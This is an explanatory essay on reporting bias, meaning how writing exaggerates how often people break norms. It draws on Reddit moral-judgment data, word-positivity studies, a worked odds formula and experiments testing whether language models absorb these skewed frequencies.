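Online forums come closer to what people actually do because the writers describe their own lives. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) wanted to train models to predict moral judgments, but they worried that reporting bias would make both fiction and nonfiction misleading about the situations people face. So they chose r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done or are considering, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users vote in the comments.

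Their dataset has 32,766 of these stories, from November 2018 to April 2019, and 626,714 votes. Lourie and colleagues report how the votes divide in a sample of 2,500 stories:

- 54.4% say that someone other than the author is in the wrong.
- 29.8% say that the author is.
- 4.8% say that everybody is.
- 8.9% say that nobody is.
- 2.1% ask for more information.

The first three figures add up to 89%, the share of votes finding that somebody did something wrong. No survey records what share of ordinary encounters involve wrongdoing, but it must be far lower. The forum's purpose guarantees a large surplus of conflict, because people don't ask strangers to judge encounters in which everyone behaved well. This was an advantage for Lourie and colleagues, who were looking for ethical situations and didn't need them to be typical.

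Whether forum posts also overrepresent wrongdoing by the posters themselves depends on the comparison. Only 34.6% of votes blame the poster, alone or with everybody else, while 59.2% blame another person. If both sides of a dispute were equally likely to be at fault and equally likely to post about it, the two figures should be about the same, so by that standard posters look better than the people they quarrel with. But compared with everything posters do in a normal week, a third of the votes going against them is surely far above average. A forum can therefore make wrongdoing look very common without making its posters look like the main culprits.

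Voters may judge posters so favorably for several reasons. They hear only the poster's side. Some people may post because they expect to win and want to show a friend the result, and people who know they behaved badly have less reason to ask. All of this would lead a reader to overestimate how often other people are to blame.

The voting categories may add to this. In one example from the dataset, the author said "Sorry, not interested" to a door-to-door salesperson and closed the door before he could speak. All seven voters used the abbreviation for "not the asshole", which the dataset records as a judgment that the salesperson was in the wrong. The voters may have objected to his calling uninvited, but some may have meant only that the author had done nothing bad, in which case their votes belong with those that blame nobody. If many voters use the abbreviation this loosely, the 54.4% figure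 is too high and the 8.9% figure too low.

Lourie and colleagues tallied votes rather than stories, so the percentages also lean toward the kinds of dispute that attract many votes. Half the stories in the full dataset have eight votes or fewer, but a few have so many that the average is about 19. Some stories also describe things the writer has not done yet and may never do.

The forum does include offences too trivial for newspapers to report. For a related collection of simple dilemmas, Lourie and colleagues took short descriptions of actions from the stories and asked people which of two was less ethical. One pair consists of telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five judges thought that telling the family to quiet the toddler was worse. If people wrote only to interest an audience, such offences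 would hardly ever appear, but someone who wants a verdict has a reason to describe them. A collection of text that combined newspapers with forums like this one would therefore contain both very serious violations and very petty ones.

It would still contain little about how common any of them are, because the votes, like complaints about lateness, show only what people approve of.

### Why most words are still positive

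This may seem to conflict with the well-known finding that human language leans toward the positive. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) collected the most common words from 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including books, tweets, song lyrics, film subtitles and web pages. Native speakers rated about 100,000 words from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral, and each word received 50 ratings. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5. The English part of the work goes back to *Positivity of the English language*, in which Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011) found the same bias in more than 10,000 common English words.

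The lean toward cheerful words isn't limited to a few very common ones. Dodds and colleagues found that the average happiness rating hardly changes between the most common words and less common ones. In the *New York Times*, a straight line fitted to the ratings falls only from about 5.6 for the most frequent words to about 5.4 for the 5,000th.

The *New York Times* is also one of the papers in which homicide and terrorism took up more than half the coverage of causes of death. Its median word in Dodds and colleagues' collection was nonetheless happier than the median word on English-language Twitter or in English song lyrics. The articles in that collection are older than the coverage of deaths, but the paper probably reported on murder then too. Evidently, a newspaper can report many killings and still use a vocabulary that people find mildly pleasant.

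One reason is that the ratings apply to single words, while reporting bias concerns events. In the sentence "A drunk driver killed a beloved teacher on her way home from a birthday party," most people would probably rate "beloved", "home", "birthday" and "party" high, and "drunk" and "killed" low. The pleasant words outnumber the unpleasant ones, but the only event the sentence reports is a death that someone caused by breaking the law, and the pleasant words make the story worse. Upworthy's headlines also contained more positive words than negative ones.

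The other reason is that a mostly positive text can still exaggerate how common negative events are. Counting positive and negative words compares parts of a text with each other, whereas reporting bias is a difference between the text and the world. Suppose that a shop assistant serves 1,000 customers, of whom ten are rude. Her diary mentions half of the rude ones and one in 40 of the others, which comes to five rude customers and about 25 pleasant ones. The diary is mostly cheerful, but it makes rudeness look about 17 times as common as it was.

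Dodds and colleagues note that individual texts can be negative, and that a general lean toward the positive doesn't make bad experiences any less noticeable. In *Moby-Dick*, they found that the average happiness rating of the words was well below its opening level by the last tenth of the book, where words like "die", "shot" and "evil" become more common.

Positive words don't show that people are writing about compliance with norms. Words like "love" and "win" score highly for positivity because they refer to things people enjoy, but some of those things, such as winning a race, are also unusual. Paying a bill or waiting in a queue is neither happy nor sad, so a writer who described only delightful events could omit ordinary good behaviour as completely as a crime reporter does.

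## How does the skew change the norms a learner infers?

The shop assistant's diary made rudeness look about 17 times as common as it was. The size of such an error depends on three quantities. Let *v* be the share of occasions on which people break a norm, *a* the mention probability of a violation, and *b* the mention probability of an act of compliance. Out of *N* occasions, writers will mention about *N* × *v* × *a* violations and *N* × (1 − *v*) × *b* acts of compliance. Dividing the mentions of violations by the mentions of compliance gives the odds of violation in the text:

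odds in the text = [*v* / (1 − *v*)] × (*a* / *b*)

The part in square brackets is the true odds of violation, which reporting bias multiplies by *a*/*b*. The number of occasions and the overall amount people write both cancel out. If everybody wrote twice as much about everything, *a* and *b* would both double and the odds in the text would stay the same.

In an invented example, diners eat 100,000 meals at a restaurant chain and leave 1% of them unpaid. People mention 20% of the unpaid meals in writing, but only 0.1% of the paid ones. That makes 200 mentions of the 1,000 unpaid meals and 99 mentions of the 99,000 paid ones. Violations are therefore about 67% of the mentions (200 of 299), although 99% of the meals were paid for. The ratio of the two reporting rates, *a*/*b*, is 200, which turns true odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 200 to 99 in the text.

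A learner who ignored reporting bias would conclude that two diners in three leave without paying. Gordon and Van Durme point out that researchers extracting knowledge from text often tacitly assume that people write about things roughly as often as they happen, which amounts to setting *a*/*b* to 1.

The same ratio doesn't distort every norm equally. The table below keeps *a*/*b* at 200 and varies how many meals go unpaid.

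| Meals that go unpaid | Share of mentions that describe an unpaid meal | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 196 times |
| 0.1% | 17% | 167 times |
| 1% | 67% | 67 times |
| 10% | 96% | 10 times |
| 50% | 99.5% | 2 times |

The exaggeration is greatest for rare violations. When violations are common, different rates are hard to distinguish, and a reader could hardly tell a restaurant where a tenth of the diners walk out from one where half do.

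### Working backwards from the text

Anyone who knew *a*/*b* could undo the distortion by dividing the odds in the text by it. In the restaurant example, dividing 200/99 by 200 gives odds of 1/99, which is the correct rate of 1%. But a learner who assumed that *a*/*b* was 100 would conclude that about 2% of meals go unpaid, and one who assumed 400 would conclude that about 0.5% do. When violations are rare, getting the ratio wrong by a factor of two makes the estimate wrong by about the same factor.

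More text would not correct a wrong ratio. It would only reduce the error from chance, which with 299 mentions could move the estimate between roughly 0.8% and 1.3%. The text supplies a single figure, 67%, and many pairs of *v* and *a*/*b* fit it perfectly. Perhaps 1% of diners leave without paying and writers are 200 times more likely to mention them than those who pay, or perhaps half of diners do and writers are only twice as likely to mention them.

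It is hard to see how a learner could guess the ratio to within a factor of two. In the six American newspapers that Dailey and Wenger studied, a murder received about 220 times as many stories as a theft, so even two crimes in the same papers can have very different mention probabilities. Their figures also don't help with *b*, because nobody counted the purchases that went ahead as usual. (Some algorithms try to estimate what writers left out from the text itself.)

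The ratio may also change with what the learner is trying to estimate. Dailey and Wenger suggested that an ordinary crime stops being news where crime is commonplace. Suppose a second restaurant chain also serves 100,000 meals, but 10% go unpaid, and people are so used to this that they mention only 2% of the cases. That again makes 200 mentions. If the 90,000 payments get 90 mentions, violations make up 69% of all mentions, compared with 67% at the first chain. A learner who applied the same ratio to both chains would conclude that their diners were almost equally honest, although diners at the second are ten times as likely to leave without paying.

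### Data missing at random and not at random

Statisticians would describe the 99,701 meals that nobody wrote about as missing data. Whether missing data are a serious problem depends on why they are missing. If a fire destroyed a random half of the restaurant reviews, the surviving half would still accurately represent the full set, apart from chance variation.

Data are "missing at random" in a looser sense when the chance of a record depends only on things the learner can observe. Suppose people review 10% of meals in a city and 1% of meals in a village, whether or not the diner paid, and the two places serve the same number of meals. If 2% of city meals and 1% of village meals go unpaid, the overall rate is 1.5%. Pooling the reviews would give 1.9%, because most of them come from the city. But a learner who knew where each review came from could work out the two rates separately and average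 them to get 1.5%.

Data are "missing not at random" when the chance of recording a fact depends on the fact itself, even after accounting for the observed data. This happens in the restaurant example, where people are more likely to mention a meal because nobody paid for it. Sorting the reviews by town, year or price wouldn't help if writers in every group preferred to write about unpaid meals.

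Even knowing the total number of meals would help little. The learner would still know what only 299 diners did: 200 left without paying and 99 paid. Without an assumption about the rest, the share of unpaid meals could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.9%.

The standard remedy is to check some of the missing cases. If the owner looked up the till records for 1,000 randomly chosen meals that nobody had written about, she would find about eight unpaid ones and could then estimate the overall rate quite well. A learner that has only text can't do this. Diners do a rough version of it whenever they watch other people pay.

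There is some evidence that such first-hand knowledge matters. In *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023), 283 Americans compared how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in 2005 and in 2020, on a seven-point scale. They thought that people in general had become worse by 0.36 points, but that the people who had been in their own lives throughout that time had improved by 0.23 points.

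Mastroianni and Gilbert think people are wrong to believe that others in general are becoming less moral. They collected 107 survey questions about current behaviour that pollsters had asked almost 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020, such as whether the respondent had been treated with respect the day before. The answers hardly changed, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation on average. They suggest that people hear too much about strangers behaving badly, partly because of the mass media.

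By itself, a constant skew would make every year look equally bad, and nobody would perceive a decline. So Mastroianni and Gilbert add a second cause: bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. They say their results don't prove that either cause is responsible. People could also think well of their friends for reasons unrelated to the news.

### When a few people do most of the writing

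So far the formula has applied to violations, which writers either mention or don't. It also applies to people if *a* and *b* stand for the average number of posts by two kinds of person. It then shows how a small group can dominate a forum by posting a lot.

In their review of social media research, *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue that norms online tend to be more extreme than norms offline, partly because a prolific minority writes much of what everyone else reads. Readers who take the online norms as a guide to other people can misjudge the norms of their own group, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

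Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting mistake in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. They started from an existing analysis of Reddit that used software to find comments that nine in ten people would probably consider severely toxic. Over 18 months, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one such comment. Those accounts wrote 33.3% of all content on Reddit, including their harmless comments. Applied to these figures, the formula gives an average of about 16 times as much content per account in this group as per account outside it.

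Lee and colleagues explained the analysis to 295 Americans and asked them to guess its results. On average, participants guessed that 38% of accounts had posted something toxic and that these accounts had written 38% of the content. Their guess for content was nearly right, but their guess for accounts was more than 12 times too high. The two guesses are almost the same, as if participants had assumed that toxic accounts post no more than other accounts, which again sets the ratio to 1.

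Misunderstanding the word "toxic" doesn't seem to explain the result. In a second study, 185 people were good at picking out the comments that the software had classified as severely toxic, but all but eight still overestimated the number of accounts responsible. However, if a comment counts as toxic when only half of people would object to it, the true share of accounts rises to 33.1%, not far below the average guess of 41% across the paper's three studies.

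Some of the error may also come from how people guess percentages they don't know. They tend to avoid the extremes, so they overestimate small groups of every kind. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and their participants might have made a similar mistake about a minority that rarely posts.

In a third study, with 611 people, Lee and colleagues told some participants the correct figures for Reddit, along with findings from two related studies, one about false news on Facebook. Compared with a control group that read about the history of Reddit, these participants felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country. But they were no less cynical about other people and no more trusting.

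*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) says that people commonly overestimate average exposure to problematic content. If this is right, the typical social media user gets a less distorted view than the funhouse mirror suggests. A program that read a whole forum would not have this limited exposure, because it would read every post by the prolific minority.

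### How a violation can teach a rule

A learner who thinks that two diners in three leave without paying can still know that diners ought to pay. Reports of violations often show what people think of the act because they include blame, surprise or punishment, as in "He ran off without paying, and the police arrested him."

The formula helps to explain why such reports are better evidence of the injunctive norm than of the descriptive one. A learner has to compare reports of violations with reports of compliance to infer the descriptive norm, so *a*/*b* distorts the answer. It can infer the injunctive norm from the reports of violations alone, by counting how many express disapproval. If 150 of the 200 reports of unpaid meals do, the share is 75%, and it would still be 75% if people wrote twice as often about unpaid meals or never wrote about payments.

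This works only if writers don't choose which violations to report by how angry they are. They probably do, so 75% may overestimate how often people mind. But a learner would probably still get the direction of the judgment right. Writers would have to leave out a great many cases of approval before a learner concluded that diners should leave without paying.

People seem able to learn rules from violations alone. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) tried to explain why many moral rules forbid causing harm but not allowing it. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by doing something that led to a particular outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to cases in which someone had failed to prevent the outcome.

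Nichols and colleagues explain this with the "size principle", which psychologists also use to explain how people learn the meanings of words. If two rules fit the examples, the narrower one is more likely, because the broader one would probably have produced some examples outside the narrow range. In an invented example, a narrow rule forbids ten ways of causing damage, and a broad rule forbids those ten plus ten ways of letting damage happen. If every violation is equally likely to come up, each act that both rules forbid has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. One such act therefore favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1, and three favour it by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1.

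This reasoning assumes that the examples are a fair sample of violations, and reporting bias undermines that assumption. If writers report people who cause damage and ignore people who let it happen, each reported example has a probability of 1/10 under either rule. The examples then give no evidence about which rule is correct, but a learner who still applies the size principle will grow more confident in the narrow one with each example. So reporting bias can, after all, distort the injunctive norm a learner infers, by making the rule look narrower than it is. The experiments don't test this, because the researchers chose the examples themselves.

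The same problem can affect who a rule seems to apply to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight violations of an unfamiliar rule, with the rule-breakers drawn from one of two unfamiliar groups. They argue that people don't need an inborn tribal bias to learn rules that cover only some groups, since learners who follow simple principles of statistical inference will acquire such a rule whenever the evidence fits it. That makes it important where the evidence comes from. If newspapers reported fare-dodging only when teenagers did it, a newcomer might conclude that only teenagers have to buy tickets. (Most readers would know better, and might conclude instead that only teenagers dodge fares.)

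Learners generally assume that a rule is narrow unless they see evidence to the contrary, as May notes in *Review of Nichols*. His examples include rules against stealing that protect only members of one's own community. Evidence that such a rule also protects outsiders would often be a report that somebody objected to a theft from one.

The size principle may not fully explain this inference. According to *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017), participants in the earlier research needed only a single example to infer that a rule covered only actions, yet one case in the invented example above favours the narrow rule by just 2 to 1. The paper proposes that people learn to expect rules about actions because most of the rules they have met before were about actions, though this expectation may instead be inborn. Its three studies indicate that people can use violations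 of several rules to form an expectation about the next rule. If so, a skewed set of reports could mislead a learner about rules that the reports never mentioned.

### Rules that reports of violations don't reveal

Some rules never appear in text because hardly anybody breaks them. If one diner in ten million ate from a stranger's plate, 100,000 meals would produce 0.01 such incidents on average, so there would usually be nothing to write about. A learner could still infer the rule from a more general one about other people's property. Rarity alone doesn't keep a rule out of text, since fiction and law codes describe some crimes that almost nobody commits. The rules most likely to be absent are those that people neither break nor find interesting to imagine breaking.

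Other violations are common but too trivial to report. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a paper on moral behaviour online, cites evidence that people feel more outrage about immoral acts they learn of online than about those they witness in person. It infers that the acts online are more extreme. That is plausible, but the evidence is about people's reactions, and reading about an act online might make it seem worse. If the inference is right, a learner can pick up rules against serious wrongdoing from text better than small everyday rules, such as how close to stand in a queue. Forums where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour are a partial exception.

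Many reports also don't say whether the act was wrong. Someone who writes "we left without paying" in a funny story about student life may assume that readers know the rule. Writers leave out disapproval, as they leave out payments, because they expect readers to take it for granted. They do this most when agreement is strongest. Few people, for example, bother to add that a murder was wrong. A learner who already knows the rule loses nothing, but one who doesn't know it sees only that people do this, and may infer that it is acceptable.

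People write many explicit judgments about rules they disagree on. Americans often argue about how much to tip a waiter but hardly ever about whether to pay for the meal. A learner who judged a rule's importance by how often people explicitly discuss it would conclude that tipping matters more than paying.

Such a learner could also get the balance of opinion wrong, because the formula applies to opinions as well as to acts. Suppose 10% of people oppose tipping, and opponents are six times as likely as everyone else to write about it. The true odds of opposition are 1 to 9, so the odds in the text are 6 to 9, and 40% of the posts will be against tipping. Opinion would then look closely divided, although 90% of people accept the custom.

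### How angry the writers seem

A text can also mislead readers about how strongly people disapprove. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) studied this on Twitter in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*. They used software to find tweets about contentious subjects in American politics, such as Amy Coney Barrett's nomination to the Supreme Court, and to classify how much outrage the tweets expressed. Within 15 minutes of a tweet, the researchers messaged its author to ask how outraged and how happy the author had felt while writing it, each on a seven-point scale. Other people then read the tweets without the authors' names and judged the authors' feelings on the same scale.

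The readers saw more outrage than the authors reported. The difference was 0.59 points in the first study, with 133 authors and 110 readers, and 0.58 in a second, with 200 authors and 190 readers. It was 0.62 in a third, in which another 350 readers judged the same tweets as in the second. The difference for happiness was not significant. Carriere (2026) reanalyzed the data in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* and found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in these three studies, but the effects remained after he corrected it.

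Brady and colleagues couldn't fully determine whether readers had misread the tweets or authors had exaggerated their anger to impress their followers. Readers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, which suggests that at least some of the error came from readers' expectations. The correlation was weak, though (about 0.2). Some authors may also have calmed down within a few minutes, or not wanted to tell a researcher how angry they had been.

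The cause makes little difference to what people learn about norms from text, because they see only the words, not the writer's feelings. Brady and colleagues tested what happens when people read many such messages together. They built two imitation Twitter feeds from the tweets they had collected. The tweeters had reported the same average level of outrage in both feeds, but one feed contained tweets whose outrage readers had greatly overestimated, and the other contained tweets that readers had judged more accurately.

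They randomly assigned 600 people to read one of the feeds and rate how outraged the network's members were as a group. The average was 5.82 out of 7 for the feed with the overestimated tweets and 3.53 for the other. Earlier readers who judged the overestimated tweets one at a time gave an average of 5.30, so people who saw the whole feed seem to have given extra weight to the angriest messages. The odds formula leaves out this added distortion because it treats learners as counting every mention equally.

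The feeds also affected what people thought was acceptable. In the last experiment, 1,200 people read one of the same two feeds and then judged how socially appropriate it would be to post various new tweets to that network. Those who had read the overestimated tweets considered outraged messages more appropriate, relative to neutral ones, than the other group did (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). They also thought members of the network felt much colder toward their political opponents, at about 16 on a "feeling thermometer", compared with 48 in the other group.

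These differences between the two feeds don't show that either group of participants misjudged the network, because the researchers knew how individual authors said they felt but had no independent measure of what the network as a whole approved of.

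## Do language models take over the distorted frequencies?

The odds formula describes a learner that treats the frequency of events in text as their frequency in the world. Only experiments can show whether language models learn this way, and most of the relevant experiments used models from 2018 to 2022, which are far less capable than current models.

### Breathing and murder in early models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated some of Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They used American statistics to estimate how often 20 things happen to a person in an average lifetime. For example, a person takes about 660 million breaths and dies once, and one death in 229 is a murder.

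They took the text frequencies from Google's web counts for phrases like "person is breathing." They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The person is …" and recorded each model's score for each verb. They then scaled each set of numbers to add up to 100%. The table shows five of the acts.

| Act | Real life | Web counts | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 53% | 9.2% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
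| Breathing | 24% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Dying | almost 0 | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 1.4% |
| Being arrested | almost 0 | 5.1% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Being murdered | almost 0 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

To summarize how far each source was from real life, Shwartz and Choi used a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(act) is an act's real share and Q(act) is its share in a source, the divergence is

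D = Σ P(act) × log [P(act) / Q(act)]

This measure is zero when the two sets of shares match, and it grows as the source gives less weight to things that happen often. Breathing has a share of 24.2% in real life and 0.351% in the web counts, so it contributes 0.242 × log(0.242 / 0.00351), or about 1.02. The total was 2.94 for the web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. By this measure, all three models were further from real life than the web counts were.

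But KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a source exaggerates murder. The formula multiplies each term by the act's real share, so murder adds practically nothing to the total, however large the exaggeration. Thinking, breathing and blinking make up 89% of the real total, and the divergence mostly reflects how far a source underrates them. BERT's total is also puzzling, because the paper's appendix puts BERT closer to real life than the web counts on all three. (RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave blinking no weight at all, which strictly makes the divergence infinite, so Shwartz and Choi must have left it out or adjusted it.)

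Comparing two acts within each source is more informative. People breathe about 150 billion times for every murder, yet murder gets 8.5 times as much weight as breathing in the web counts, 9.7 times as much in RoBERTa, 4.6 times in GPT-2 and 2.5 times in BERT. All three models therefore rank murder above breathing, as the web text does, but GPT-2 and BERT do so by a smaller margin. These figures count "killed" as murder, so they include some accidents.

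Shwartz and Choi conclude that models amplify the bias in their training text by overestimating very rare events. In the table above, RoBERTa overestimates all three rare events, BERT overestimates only murder, and GPT-2 overestimates none of them. GPT-2's figures are hard to compare with the others, though, because they add up to only about 4% across all 20 acts. The rest probably went to talking, which Shwartz and Choi searched for but left out of the published table.

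Even RoBERTa's result doesn't prove that the model added a skew of its own. The web counts don't come from RoBERTa's training text, which may have contained more crime news. The question put to the models was also odd, because hardly anyone writes "the person is breathing" about somebody in good health, while police and reporters often write that a person is missing or under arrest. A model that predicted text perfectly would therefore fail this test. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a model's scores aren't frequencies, but point out that researchers often use them as a rough guide to what is plausible.

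They also had GPT-2 and its predecessor, GPT, write what happened next after an everyday event. One prompt said that a man had received a parking ticket and ended with "As a result,". The paper prints nine continuations, from three models and three methods of choosing words. The man pays in two of them, is under arrest in two and leaves his job in another. Both arrests came from beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation overall, so random sampling did not produce them. When the prompt had a man turn on a tap, water came out in several continuations, but in others a fire broke out or his blood sprayed everywhere.

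Paying a parking ticket is the sort of compliance that writers leave out, so the arrests are what reporting bias would predict. But nine examples can't show how often the models preferred drama, and "As a result" asks for a consequence, which may have discouraged dull answers. (Shwartz and Choi also tried using disconfirmed expectations to help models choose between outcomes, which usually made them less accurate.)

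### Typical colours as a test

Colour allows a better-controlled test because people can say what colour things usually are, whereas few people know how often others blink or get arrested. Shwartz and Choi included a colour test, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia, which also has reporting bias and contains phrases like "blue cat".

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, gave online workers the names of 521 common objects and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each object comes in each of 11 colours. To catch careless workers, they included spinach in every batch and rejected anyone who didn't rate it mostly green. They then sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples) and 115 that can be almost any colour (such as shirts).

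Writers mention colour least when readers can guess it. In Google's digitized books, a colour word came directly before the name of a single-colour object 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

Paik and colleagues tested 14 text-only models, including versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on sentences such as "Most bananas are …". For single-colour objects, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the colours mentioned in books but only 0.40 with people's ratings. The best model named the usual colour for 42.9% of these objects. Picking the colour that books mentioned most often with each object would have been right for 43.9%.

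They also tested CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. An image of a banana shows its colour even if the caption doesn't mention it. CLIP can't fill in blanks, so the researchers trained a small network to read colours from the model's internal representations of words, and did the same for the text-only models. They trained the networks on 311 objects, and the predictions for new objects had an average correlation with people's ratings of 0.64 for CLIP, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2.

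Images may not explain the whole advantage. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shapes, materials and sizes, and again found that models trained on images generally did better. But they also trained a version of BERT on photo captions alone, and it predicted colours better than the ordinary BERT. Such captions presumably mention ordinary things more often than encyclopedias do, so part of the improvement came from a different kind of text.

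Results also depend on how the prompts are worded. BERT named the right shape 6.7% of the time with prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand, and 76.1% of the time after a program adjusted the prompts using examples with known answers. Some of the gain may come from information in the examples about which shapes are common, rather than from knowledge BERT already had. Even so, a low score on one set of prompts is weak evidence that a model has learned only the skewed frequencies.

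Zhang and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably better, but the models they compared were all small by later standards. Liu and colleagues used Paik and colleagues' 521 objects to test GPT-3 and PaLM, whose largest versions had about 175 billion and 540 billion weights, compared with about 335 million for RoBERTa. Each model completed a sentence of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color …", and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the 11 colours.

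With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on single-colour objects rose from 19.7% for the smallest version of GPT-3 to 82.3% for the largest. PaLM improved from 53.0% to 80.8% across its three sizes. Over all the objects, PaLM's correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as it grew, while its correlation with the colours mentioned in books fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. If larger models had just memorized the text more thoroughly, their correlation with the books should have risen too.

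Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM gave the right colour for only 53.0% of single-colour objects. It did much better with them, so it could apparently give many typical colours that it didn't give by default.

It is less clear how the larger models did it. Liu and colleagues counted only colours that appear right next to an object's name, so they may have missed passages that state the typical colour in another way. The word "most" may also have helped, since people who write about green bananas seldom say that most bananas are green. In that case the models drew on the parts of the text with less reporting bias rather than correcting for it. That would be just as useful to anyone asking about typical colours, but only where someone has written a general statement about them.

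### Why colour may be easier than conduct

To name an object's usual colour, a model only needs to know which colour is most common. The equivalent question about the restaurant chain is whether most diners pay. A model could answer that correctly even if it estimated that 30% of meals went unpaid when the true figure was 1%. To judge how unusual it is to violate a descriptive norm, the model also needs to know the rate.

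The skew in text is also likely to be worse for conduct than for colour. A green banana is hardly more interesting than a yellow one, so reporting bias about colour comes mainly from economy, as writers leave out what readers already assume. Interest and selection add to the bias about thefts and murders, which leaves a larger distortion for a model to correct.

A model could learn the colour of bananas from a few general statements because it is much the same everywhere, but punctuality varies from one office to the next, so the model would need separate evidence about each group's conduct. Liu and colleagues consider it premature to generalize from colour even to other visual knowledge.

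### Impossible events and unlikely ones

*Event knowledge in large language models* is closer to human conduct because it concerns who does what to whom. The researchers checked whether a model gave the more plausible sentence in a pair a higher probability. In some pairs the less plausible sentence was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher." In others it was only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny."

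Five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, chose correctly in 93% to 98% of the pairs with an impossible alternative. When the alternative was merely unlikely, they chose correctly in 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people's average ratings. Guessing would give 50%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events but still scored below people.

Some of the errors involved ordinary social roles. Only two of the five models gave "The principal scolded the child" a higher probability than "The child scolded the principal."

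The researchers suggest reporting bias as one possible explanation. People often write about unlikely events, which may lead models to treat them as almost normal, but they hardly ever write about impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers didn't count how often the training text mentioned the events in their sentences. A simpler explanation is that verbs like "buy" nearly always have a person as their subject, so a model can rule out the laptop from that general pattern. The pattern doesn't help with a boy tutoring a nanny, because either of them could tutor someone.

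The scores are also a crude measure of what a model has learned about events. When the researchers swapped the two people or things in a sentence, the scores of the original and swapped versions were still correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95. People's ratings of the two versions showed no such correlation. Much of a sentence's score evidently comes from its individual words, so a sentence with common words can score higher than one that describes a more common event.

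Later work casts doubt on the models' success with impossible events as well. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that under certain conditions every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to a car receiving a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". An explorer could write a ticket and a brake could not, but brakes are more closely associated with cars. If association can outweigh impossibility, it could also lead a model to give a familiar kind of story a higher probability than an ordinary event, even when the story describes something rare.

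### Current models

None of these studies had a model estimate a number, such as the share of diners who leave without paying. No known test from 2025 or 2026 compares current models' estimates of how often people do everyday or forbidden things with records of what people do, so it is untested how far these models have taken over the distorted frequencies. The results for colour give some reason to expect current models to do better than BERT or GPT-2, but they don't show how much better.

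Such a test would be feasible, since governments publish crime statistics and surveys of how people spend their time. But a model may have been trained on those statistics, in which case it could give the correct murder rate and still overrepresent murder in its stories. A good test would have to include acts with no well-known figure, and compare a model's direct answers about frequency with what it writes when not asked about it.

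The closest recent studies address other questions. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) concerns how acceptable people find various behaviours, not how common they are. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, examined judgments of motives. In their main scenario, a doctor finds out that another doctor has been charging an insurance company for treatment that never took place. In some versions he reports the fraud, and in others he says nothing. When the doctor reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 and four recent Claude models all attributed less self-interest to him, and less desire to harm his colleague, than human participants did.

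Wu and Shi also gave Gemma a similar scenario about an insurance company and had it explain the employee's behaviour in its own words. Human participants had mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on what the employee did. Such a wish appeared in at most 1% of Gemma's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

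This is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that had absorbed an exaggerated idea of how badly people behave. One possible reason is that training after pretraining makes models more charitable. Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with measurements of its internal states and found no sign that it was suppressing suspicions of malice. Its internal signal for malice was also weak. But a person who reports fraud is doing the right thing, and a model might be less charitable to the colleague who committed it. It is also unknown how often real whistleblowers act out of spite, so the human participants may have been too suspicious.

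## Do language models misjudge everyday norms as a result?

Researchers have tested recent models more thoroughly on what people approve of than on what people do. Skewed text should distort models' knowledge of what people approve of less, since reports of violations often show that people disapprove of them.

### Predicting what people find acceptable

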